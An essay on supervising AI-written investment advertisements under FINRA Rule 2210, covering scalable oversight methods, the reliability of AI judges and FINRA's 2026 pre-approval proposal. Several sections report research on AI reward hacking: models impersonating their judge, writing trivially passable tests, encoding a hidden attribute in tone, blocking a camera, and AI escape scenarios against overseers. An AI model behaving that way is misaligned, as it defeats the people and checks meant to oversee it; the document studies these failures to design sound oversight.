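FINRA's proposal would move the supervision of advertising somewhat closer to the trading approach. Free Writings' *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace mandatory approval before use with risk-based supervision. But automatic limits can't do as much for an advertisement as they can for a trade.

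Software can compare an order's price with the market price and its size with a fixed maximum. A price check might have blocked the overpriced cryptocurrency trades in *Quoine v B2C2*. Software can also check that an advertisement includes the required fee disclosure and that its performance figures match the firm's records. But an advertisement could pass both checks and still suggest that last year's return will recur. So for advertising, meeting condition C doesn't guarantee property P.

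A firm could have another model score each advertisement for how misleading it seems, and block any above a certain score. But the score would be a model's judgment, which could be wrong. An advertisement with a low score may still be misleading, whereas an order for $2 million is definitely above a $1 million limit.

Trading has a similar problem with market manipulation. A trader can mislead others about demand by placing orders that they intend to cancel. Each order may have a normal price and size, so a numerical limit won't reveal the deception. RTS 6 also requires firms to look for such patterns with automated surveillance, which may produce alerts as late as the next trading day. People then investigate the suspicious cases.

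The harm from an advertisement is also harder to limit by keeping the advertisement short. Halving the size of an order roughly halves what the firm can lose on it, but a 12-word advertisement could still persuade someone to put their whole pension into an unsuitable fund. Shortening an advertisement may even increase the harm by removing the risk warning.

The firm's incentives also differ between trading and advertising. Knight lost $460 million of its own money, far more than the $12 million penalty, so it had a strong reason to want effective limits. A broker-dealer that sets its own limits on advertising may put sales ahead of protecting investors.

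### What advertisers can borrow

Several parts of the trading rules would still be useful. The broker-dealer could name the people responsible for the model's instructions, the automatic checks and stopping the campaign. The person who writes the instructions should understand the advertising rules, for the same reason that the designer of a trading algorithm needs a qualification. The marketing team shouldn't be able to loosen the checks by itself. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the traders on that desk, and the head of marketing has a similar conflict.

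Change control is equally important. The firm could record every change to the model, its instructions, the approved claims and the automatic checks, along with who made it and who approved it. Before the campaign starts, a second person could confirm that the live system matches the approved version. This check takes very little time and addresses the mistake that led to Knight's losses.

The firm can also limit how many advertisements the model produces and how many people see them. This is especially useful if the model writes each advertisement just before somebody sees it, because there is no finished batch to sample. Suppose the campaign pauses automatically after 1,000 advertisements, of which 20 are misleading. If the principal then reads 140 at random, which takes less than five hours, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one misleading advertisement. At $1,000 each,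 the 20 misleading advertisements would already have cost investors $20,000, compared with $200,000 for the full campaign.

The pause protects investors only if someone investigates before restarting the campaign. A firm that automatically releases another 1,000 advertisements each morning will eventually publish all 200 misleading ones.

A stop function would let the firm withdraw the remaining advertisements quickly. It should work on every platform without the platform's permission. The firm also needs to know which model and instructions produced each advertisement. If an investor complains that one left out the fees, staff can then find others produced by the same model and instructions and stop those first.

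Like a trading kill function, this can't undo what has already happened. Knowing when to use it may also be harder. Knight's staff could see an unusual position growing soon after the market opened, but a misleading advertisement may look like a success because many people click on it. The firm would need to monitor complaints and regularly read popular advertisements, as well as track clicks and sales.

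The firm should also reapprove the system regularly and after any material change. An annual review may be too infrequent for advertising, because a claim such as "another strong year" can become misleading within months. The broker-dealer could make its approval expire each month, much as a customer's permission for a broker to choose the time and price of a trade expires at the end of the day. The campaign would then stop unless the principal reviewed recent advertisements and decided to continue it.

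## Using AI to check AI output on a person's behalf

Another model might detect a misleading sentence, which a trading limit can't do. The broker-dealer could have an AI judge read all 10,000 advertisements and send the principal only the doubtful ones. The principal would then have approved the judge, which would have passed most of the advertisements. This is a form of scalable oversight, an attempt to use limited human judgment to oversee work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

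### Learning from a sample of choices

Many chatbots are already trained using a stand-in for human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

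For the fund, the principal might compare 500 pairs of advertisements, which would take about 33 hours. The reward model gives each advertisement a score, r, and the developers adjust the model until its scores fit the principal's choices as well as possible. They usually assume that:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If advertisement A scores two points higher than advertisement B, the model predicts that the principal would choose A 88% of the time. The model can score all 10,000 advertisements, including those the principal has never seen.

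The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. The comparisons therefore show which advertisement the principal prefers, but not whether either is fit to run. If both leave out the fees, the principal still has to choose one. To find a passing score, the developers must also ask the principal to accept or refuse some advertisements outright.

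A reward model also learns whatever else influenced the choices. Liu and colleagues mention length, persuasiveness and agreement with the evaluator's own views. If the principal tends to prefer confident advertisements, the model will learn to reward confidence. Training against its scores can then make the problem worse, as with any imperfect objective.

Developers can also have an AI judge make the comparisons instead of people. In this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge provides the reward. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model first criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A judge then applies the same principles to choose between pairs of answers.

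A person can read and approve a page of principles, but the AI judge still has to apply them. The person may approve "never imply that past performance will recur" without having considered whether "Same Managers, Same Strategy" implies it when it appears below last year's return, which leaves the AI judge to decide.

### Approval as the goal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed making approval itself the goal. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that always picks the action its operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". Such an agent would not leave out the fund's fees to get more clicks if it predicted that the principal would object. Christiano thought this would be easier to define than a complete goal, and more robust to errors. The principal would only have to judge whether an action was good, without listing in advance everything that matters about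 the result.

But a person may not be able to tell whether an action is good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme for learning what users intend from their feedback, which depends on users being able to judge what an agent does. Christiano's answer to this difficulty was amplification, which gives the person more help as the model improves:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
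2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to produce such answers directly.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved model and harder questions.

To decide whether advertisement 7,214 is misleading, the principal might ask one copy of the AI whether the return matches the fund's records, another when the chart begins, and a third whether the fees appear. This would catch many faults. But if nobody asks what the headlines imply together, the advertisement could still be misleading even if every answer is reassuring.

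### Debate and critique

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. One model might argue that advertisement 7,214 is misleading because its chart begins at the bottom of a market crash, a claim the principal could check. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered without help, unless the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

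*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and several alternatives on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

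This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes. However, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the debate group started ten points lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve. The most confident participants were more reliable. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of the total.

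AI judges gained less. With no beliefs given in advance, GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five proprietary models tested to show a statistically significant gain, rising from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%.

Rhetorical tricks can also help a debater win. Liu and colleagues had 369 people read debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as extra length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants identified which side had used a trick. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

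Debate also does little to reduce how much the principal has to read. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full-length debate would take two and a half minutes to read at four words a second. Reading one for each of the 10,000 advertisements would take the principal 417 hours, compared with 333 hours to review the advertisements themselves. Debate is more useful for a small number of difficult cases, or for training a model that will then work without the principal.

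A critique model gives the principal less to read because it only points out possible faults. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. They did this with and without a critic. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

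When the researchers also trained a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the correct answers. However, they had to limit the length of the critiques, because in early tests the critic won almost every time by writing long ones. With an even weaker judge, the critic also invented quotations. The study had no human judges, and mathematical answers are easier to verify than whether an advertisement is misleading.

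The critic must also know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Kenton et al., 2026) reports that debate without further training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewarding a step before its result is known

A model can also learn a plan in which each step looks acceptable. Suppose the firm sends each investor two emails and rewards the model for sales. The model might learn to write a first email that makes people anxious about retirement, so that they overlook the risks mentioned in the second. A principal who approved each email separately might not notice the plan.

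Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method for this problem. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose actions to maximise different quantities:

- Ordinary training: immediate reward + expected future rewards.
- MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer considers how useful an action is likely to be later, but without seeing what happens. The model therefore gains nothing from an early step that secretly increases the reward for a later one. With MONA, the anxious first email would earn a high reward only if the overseer thought it was a good email to send.

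The researchers tested this in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. A model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the new version. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions.
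- **Moving boxes.** In a simple simulated world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the outcome when a second, fixed model made the decision. The model being trained learned to influence that decision through its tone as well. So approval works as a safeguard only if it comes from the overseer's own judgment of the step, not from the results.

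MONA can't prevent a fault that takes only one step. If the overseer likes an advertisement that leaves out the fees, the model will learn to write more like it. The method may also prevent a model from learning a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems. MONA also affects only training, so using it doesn't mean that anyone has approved the emails the model writes afterwards.

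### When the writer is more capable than the judge

A firm might use an older or cheaper model to check a newer one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this works in four games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. In one, the overseer looks for a hidden fault in code, and in another, it judges a debate. The other two are the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its developer.

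The researchers rated general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten times out of 11. They measured how performance in each game changed with general ability, and used the results to estimate an overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points stronger.

They allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage must succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would succeed only 51% of the time. Even with the best number of stages, the estimates were low:

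| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding faults in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, in the main debate test, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

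These estimates come from simplified games with models that are now old, and the researchers had told the opponents to defeat the overseer. The fund's writing model presumably isn't trying to get misleading advertisements past the judge. Still, a firm that upgrades its writing model and keeps the same judge should test the judge again.

### From 10,000 advertisements to 386

Suppose the firm's AI judge catches 95% of misleading advertisements and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. It will flag 190 of the 200 misleading advertisements and 196 of the 9,800 sound ones. The principal then reads 386 advertisements instead of 10,000, which takes about 13 hours instead of 333, but the ten misleading advertisements that the judge missed go out unread.

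The principal's task also becomes easier. About half of the 386 advertisements are misleading, and in the baggage-screening experiment people missed only 7% of targets that appeared half the time. At that rate, the principal would miss 13 of the 190 misleading ones, and 23 in total would run. That is far fewer than the 60 that might run if the principal read everything and missed 30%.

The firm must check whether its AI judge is really this good. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, found that two AI judges agreed with a person on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts. But when faults are rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of an AI judge, just as it is of a human reviewer.

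The firm therefore needs to measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does. It can then estimate the true share of misleading advertisements from the share that the judge flags:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an AI judge flags 386 of 10,000 advertisements, and a firm assumes that the judge catches 95% of misleading advertisements and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The estimated share of misleading advertisements is (3.86% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%) = 2%, or 200 advertisements. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the false-alarm rate is really 3%, the judge will flag 484 advertisements, and a firm that still assumes 2% will estimate that 305 are misleading.

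Some judges perform much worse than the one in this example. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that checked an automated ordering service for food and drink companies in South-East Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed by reading all the test conversations. At a catch rate of 20%, the fund's judge would miss 160 misleading advertisements.

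A more capable judge may not help if it lacks the necessary information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges given only an output with judges also given the facts needed to check it. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty outputs it flagged and the share of sound outputs it didn't flag, so guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, the best judge without the facts scored 58.7%, while the worst judge with them scored 77.5%. The fund's judge should therefore receive the performance records and fee schedule as well as the advertisement, because it can't otherwise check whether "Returned 18% in 2025" is true.

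### Shared blind spots

The 95% catch rate may not hold for advertisements written by a model similar to the judging model. If developers have trained the writing model to avoid faults that models easily detect, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that models miss, and the judging model may miss them too.

Suppose 100 of the 200 misleading advertisements have faults of this kind, and the judge catches only 40% of them. It still catches 95 of the other 100. The table compares this with the original example and with the 20% catch rate, assuming the same number of false alarms:

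| Judge | Misleading advertisements caught | Advertisements the principal reads | Reading time | Misleading advertisements that go out unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% | 190 | 386 | 12.9 hours | 10 |
| Shares half of the writer's blind spots | 135 | 331 | 11.0 hours | 65 |
| Catches 20% | 40 | 236 | 7.9 hours | 160 |

When an AI judge misses more problems, the principal has less to read. A firm that tracks only its reviewing costs could therefore think its advertisements have improved when the judge is failing.

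There is good evidence that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

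*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

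AI judges may also overrate writing that resembles their own. *LitReview Arena* (2026) asked experts and an AI judge to compare literature reviews. The experts ranked human-written drafts first. On overall usefulness, the AI judge rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490.

A second judge is an obvious remedy. If it also caught 95% and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would catch all but about one of the ten the first had missed. If it had the same blind spots, it might catch none of them, and it would still raise up to 196 more false alarms.

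The gain from using more than one AI judge can be small. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

The principal can look for the judge's blind spots by reading a random sample of the advertisements it passed. If 65 misleading ones remain, a sample of 294 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If ten remain, the chance is 27%. Reading the sample takes about ten hours, so the whole review would still take less than a day for each of three people. Because the sample is chosen at random, it can include misleading advertisements that the judge can't recognise, but the principal must be able to recognise them.

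### Deciding which cases to escalate

The firm could also estimate the judge's confidence in each verdict and escalate the uncertain cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The system starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one if the first judge's confidence is too low. If no judge's confidence is high enough, the system gives no verdict, and a firm could send the case to a person.

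The guarantee concerns the cases that the system does decide:

probability that a person agrees with the verdict ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the rate of disagreement the user will accept, such as 10%. To choose how confident a judge must be, the researchers collected human verdicts on about 500 cases. They started with a very strict threshold and worked out how high the disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the number of cases above the threshold. They then lowered the threshold as long as that upper estimate stayed within α. The guarantee can fail if the 500 cases happen to be unrepresentative, but the researchers limited the chance of failure to at most 10%.

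Jung and colleagues tested the system 1,000 times on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. It met the target in 90.8% of the runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the cases. GPT-4 never reached the target when it had to decide every case. On average, people also disagreed more with each other about the cases the system declined to decide, which suggests that it was escalating the right ones.

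The guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same source as the 500. It held in one test where the later outputs came from different models. But *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a later study with newer judges, found that even an improved version of the system met its target in only 51.6% of runs on one of four datasets, instead of the intended 90%. A firm should test the guarantee on its own material before relying on it.

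Agreement is also the wrong target for the fund, because a judge that passes every advertisement already agrees with a careful principal 98% of the time. The firm needs a guarantee about the share of misleading advertisements the judge catches, and 500 randomly chosen advertisements would include only about ten misleading ones. Even if the judge caught all ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the firm would need 59 misleading advertisements and a judge that caught them all. The principal would have to read about 2,950 random advertisements to find that many, which would take 98 hours. Planting misleading examples would be quicker, but they might not contain the kinds of errors the writer misses.

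A confidence score can't reveal a fault that the AI judge fails to detect. The judge may approve an advertisement with a high confidence score because it missed that the fees were left out. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges differed most from people on measures of safety, and recommends keeping human review for safety-sensitive work. A firm could follow this advice by sending every advertisement aimed at people about to retire to a human reviewer, whatever the confidence score.

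### Is predicted approval a kind of approval?

Suppose the AI judge correctly passes advertisement 7,214, in that the principal would have approved it after reading it and thinking about it carefully. Does this mean the principal has approved it?

A defender of predicted approval could point out that the AI judge examined this advertisement, while a check of a sample might have missed it. A good judge would have flagged it if it had left out the fees, so the judge's verdict is evidence about this advertisement.

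An AI's prediction of what a principal would approve might reflect the principal's values better than their actual approval does. A principal who is tired in their eighth week of reading advertisements might approve one that they would refuse after some thought. People also act on predicted approval when they can't ask, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly want the operation.

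The main objection is that predicting a person's consent is different from getting it. If A would have lent B a camera but B takes it without asking, B doesn't have A's permission, however well B knows A. Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection in 1973 to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, not even a weak one. Consent is an act that a person could have refused to perform, and a person has no chance to refuse an advertisement that an AI approves on their behalf without asking them.

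This objection still holds despite the surgeon's case. The surgeon may rely on a prediction because the patient can't answer, but would have to ask if the patient were awake. The principal can answer, but the firm has given them too much to read.

Even if the principal's role is to make a finding rather than give consent, a person still has to make that finding. A defender could argue that investors benefit from an accurate verdict whoever reaches it, which is a good reason to use an accurate judge. But a building inspector who never visited a house hasn't inspected it, even if the house is safe and the inspector would have passed it.

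It is also unclear what a person would approve "upon reflection". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If the order of the arguments can change someone's verdict, there may be no single answer for a model to predict. The model also learns from choices the principal actually made, some of them in a hurry, because nobody can collect examples from a principal with unlimited time and perfect attention.

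The principal can avoid part of the problem by agreeing in advance that the judge's verdicts will count. This is a real decision, like giving someone power of attorney, and it authorizes the release of whatever the judge passes, but the approval is still de dicto. If advertisement 7,214 turns out to omit the fees, the principal can explain why they trusted the judge and how they tested it, but they can't claim to have found the advertisement fair.

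## The proposal to end mandatory pre-approval of US investment advertising

Rule 2210 still requires the principal's approval, so the broker-dealer can't yet replace that approval with its AI judge's verdicts, however good the judge is. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, published in July 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed to drop the requirement and let each firm decide which kinds of advertising need approval in advance. The firm would then have to approve a rule for choosing which advertisements a principal reads.

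### The present rule

Rule 2210 sorts written messages by who receives them. A message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and one that goes to 25 or fewer is "correspondence". A message that goes only to institutional investors, such as banks and insurers, is an "institutional communication". Only retail communications need a principal's prior approval. For correspondence and institutional communications, the firm may write its own review procedures, which needn't require someone to read every message before it goes out. All three kinds must be fair, balanced and not misleading.

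Posts in interactive online forums are exempt, and so is material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. In its FAQ, FINRA puts general market commentary and factual explanations of retirement accounts in the second group. When the law requires a notice to members of a workplace retirement plan about changes to their investment options, a firm can also usually send it without approving or filing it. But if the firm adds a headline promoting the new options, it generally has to file the notice.

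According to FINRA, a chatbot's messages may fall into any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A standard greeting that promotes a fund to thousands of customers would be a retail communication. An answer written for one customer would normally be correspondence, so nobody has to read it in advance, but it must meet the same content standards and the firm needs procedures for reviewing such messages. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also applies.

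Counting recipients could exempt personalized advertising from pre-approval. If the fund's model writes 10,000 advertisements and 1,000 people see each one, every advertisement is a retail communication. But if it writes a new one for every reader, no version reaches more than 25 people. On a literal reading, each would then be correspondence, and the firm could send millions without a principal approving any of them. FINRA could argue that near-identical advertisements are one communication, but it would then have to decide how similar they must be.

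### What firms would do instead

Under the FINRA proposal, each firm would write procedures stating which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. In drawing up these procedures, it should consider eight factors:

1. how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm and its staff are with it
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to contribute to it
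3. whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services
4. whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company
5. whether the communication appears to be tailored to a particular audience or person
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium and the method of distribution
8. any earlier problems with communications about the same products or services, or that used the same methods

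The factors have no weights, and no combination of them makes approval compulsory. Two firms could use the list to justify opposite conclusions about whether the same fund campaign needs approval.

A firm that doesn't review everything in advance would have to train its staff in its procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures. It would also have to keep evidence of all this and show it to FINRA on request. The firm would remain fully responsible for what it publishes, and the content standards would not change. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use. Firms that prefer to approve everything in advance could still do so.

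FINRA proposes the change partly because firms find it hard to tell which AI-generated messages need approval. This depends on both content and distribution, and the speed and volume of AI output make the problem worse. FINRA also says that fixed and interactive content have become harder to tell apart on social media, since other people can comment in real time on a post that only its author can edit. Some firms and other commenters told FINRA that mandatory approval doesn't fit with extensive use of AI to review communications. FINRA already accepts AI tools as part of a firm's supervision, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

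These are good reasons to think the present rule is expensive and hard to apply, but they don't show that it fails to protect investors. A firm that can't read 10,000 advertisements could run 500, which a principal could read in 17 hours. FINRA acknowledges that oversight of some communications may decline, but expects no "material loss of investor protections", partly because firms will still be responsible for the content. That responsibility does little to deter a firm that expects nobody to notice its misleading advertisements.

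### What the filing data can establish

FINRA's staff review the communications that firms must file and tell each firm whether they comply. The FINRA proposal includes figures for 2023 to 2025:

| Filings | Number | Share noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Filed after first use** | 172,898 | 10% |
| Of these, communications about registered funds | 150,295 | 10% |
| **Filed before first use** | 4,501 | 24% |
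| Of these, filings by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Of these, fund rankings or comparisons that firms published themselves | 1,315 | 13% |

"Noncompliant" includes technical violations, so the 10% isn't the share of communications that misled investors.

Advertisements filed in advance had a higher noncompliance rate (24%) than those filed after use, mostly because of new firms, which submitted 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant advance filings. Without new firms, the rate falls to about 6%, which is lower than the rate for advertisements filed after use.

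This affects another part of the proposal. Firms must currently file self-published fund rankings and comparisons at least ten business days before using them, and make any changes FINRA requires before publishing. FINRA wants to let them publish first and file within ten business days. It argues that the risk is low, partly because 13% is well below 24%. But established firms would be a fairer comparison, and the rate for other fund communications is lower, at 10%.

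The 90% compliance rate among later filings doesn't measure what approval achieves, though supporters of mandatory approval might cite it and opponents might cite the 10% that didn't comply. A principal had to approve every one of these communications before the firm filed it, so the data leave out the drafts that principals refused or rewrote. The final noncompliance rate would be 10% if 30% of drafts were noncompliant and principals corrected two thirds of them, but also if 10% were noncompliant and principals corrected none. The data also can't show whether employees write more carefully when they know a principal will read the result.

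The filings are also a selected group, because FINRA counted only compulsory ones, which mostly concern particular products or come from new firms. Firms in the data submitted 299 communications on average, but the median firm submitted only eight, so a small number of firms must account for most of the total. There is no comparable group of advertisements that went out without approval.

The 69% is the most revealing figure because a qualified principal at a new firm approved each of those 889 noncompliant communications. FINRA takes the high rate as evidence that its review helps new firms, and wants the one-year period of required advance filing to start with a firm's first filing. The period now starts when the firm becomes a member, and about 60% of the new firms that filed anything waited at least 91 business days after that to file.

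The same figure suggests that a principal's approval gives investors little protection when the firm is inexperienced. But it is also a reason to be cautious about the proposal, because a principal who can't recognize a noncompliant advertisement may not be good at deciding which categories are safe to leave unread. FINRA would keep one safeguard against this by still requiring new firms to file widely distributed communications before use, with a principal approving each one first.

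FINRA could get better evidence from an experiment that lets volunteer firms skip prior approval for a random half of their lower-risk advertisements, with FINRA staff reviewing both halves. If approval reduced the noncompliance rate from 13% to 10%, about 1,800 advertisements in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The staff already review about 58,000 communications each year after their first use, so another 3,600 seems manageable.

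### Sampling messages or supervising the model

FINRA accepted comments until 11 September 2026. Several people who work in compliance supported the change. Sean Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, argued that communications differ in risk and that uniform review before use is the wrong approach. A year earlier, the Financial Services Institute, a trade group, had urged FINRA to consider a risk-based approach to advertising approval, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025).

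Even supporters of the proposal asked what would be enough to comply. One asked whether a firm whose staff produce large amounts of AI-generated content would have to review every item to decide how risky it is, or could rely on a documented sampling method.

The proposal saves a firm no reading if the firm must read every advertisement to find out which ones are low-risk. Software can apply some of the eight factors fairly easily, because it can identify the product, the medium and any performance figures. It is harder to tell whether a friendly post about retirement amounts to a recommendation. An AI judge could make that decision, but the principal would then never see the advertisements it wrongly judged to be low-risk.

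Sampling would give only an estimate of the share of advertisements that are misleading, and FINRA hasn't specified what share a firm's procedures may let through. The content standards prohibit all misleading advertisements, but the procedures need only be "reasonably designed" to ensure compliance, which presumably leaves room for some mistakes.

Jaime Arroyave, who spent several years in compliance technology at a broker-dealer, objects that "reasonably designed" is too vague. Firms acting in good faith could build very different systems and learn which one FINRA prefers only when it takes action against them. Arroyave wants FINRA to provide worked examples. These would help, but firms might copy them instead of thinking about their own risks, which would undo some of the flexibility FINRA is trying to create.

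Another individual commenter argues that firms should supervise the model instead of each message. Banks already have a discipline for this, called model risk management, which they apply to models that estimate, for example, which borrowers will default. US bank regulators set out its principles in guidance in 2011. For the fund's advertising model, the commenter's proposal would involve several steps:

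- Before launch, the firm tests the model for the faults that Rule 2210 prohibits, such as misleading performance claims and missing risk warnings, and records where it fails.
- During the campaign, staff monitor the advertisements for the same faults. If the rate passes a set threshold, they escalate the problem.
- A person reads the high-risk advertisements, and the firm samples the rest.
- People independent of the marketing team challenge the results, and the firm documents the whole system so that FINRA can examine it.

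This is much more demanding than a signature on a campaign plan. It could also prevent harm that a principal reading individual advertisements wouldn't, because a fault found before launch can be kept out of every advertisement the model later writes.

The comparison with banking has limits. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan and can compare the result with the model's prediction. Advertisements don't produce such a clear result, because many investors never realize that one misled them, so the firm needs people to judge a good sample of the model's output. The commenter regards reading any one of 10,000 AI-written advertisements as an empty gesture. That is fair if a principal approves the rest based on that one, but reading a few hundred chosen at random is one of the best ways to find out how the model behaves.

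The AI judge needs supervision too. Arroyave suggests recording which version of the judge assessed each communication, tracking its missed faults and false alarms, and making a named person accountable. Arroyave also wants people to review slang and ambiguous language, such as "we killed that trade". Current models can probably handle most slang. "Same Managers, Same Strategy" is a harder case, because the words are clear and the problem depends on what appears next to them.

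Arroyave argues, more basically, that a firm can't review a message it never recorded. If a platform rewrites an advertisement after launch, as True Classic said Meta did, the broker-dealer may have no copy of what investors saw, so even excellent procedures could miss that advertisement.

The International Council for Derivative Trading, which awards professional qualifications, focuses on the second of the eight factors (ICFDT, 2026). It argues that firms have no reliable way to assess the "qualifications and experience" of whoever prepared a communication, so they will copy the phrase into their procedures and ignore it. With AI-generated material, it isn't clear who the preparer is. ICFDT proposes assessing the person who carried out or supervised the validation, and recording that person's name. It admits that it would benefit if qualifications counted for more, but recording the name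 is sensible regardless. Without a named validator, a firm might assess the employee who typed the instruction, who may know very little about how the model behaves.

### Opposition and next steps

The sharpest criticism from investors' representatives concerned a separate change to Rule 2210 that lets firms show projected returns to some investors. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed the change, saying the industry has long regarded such projections as misleading in most circumstances. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, was concerned that retail investors could misinterpret projections or rely on them too much. In an earlier letter, NASAA (2025) had warned about firms using AI that they don't fully understand, vet and test. Neither organization was responding to Notice 26-14 in these letters, but NASAA's warning about AI applies directly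 to it, because a firm that doesn't understand its model would be poorly placed to decide which of the model's advertisements can run unread.

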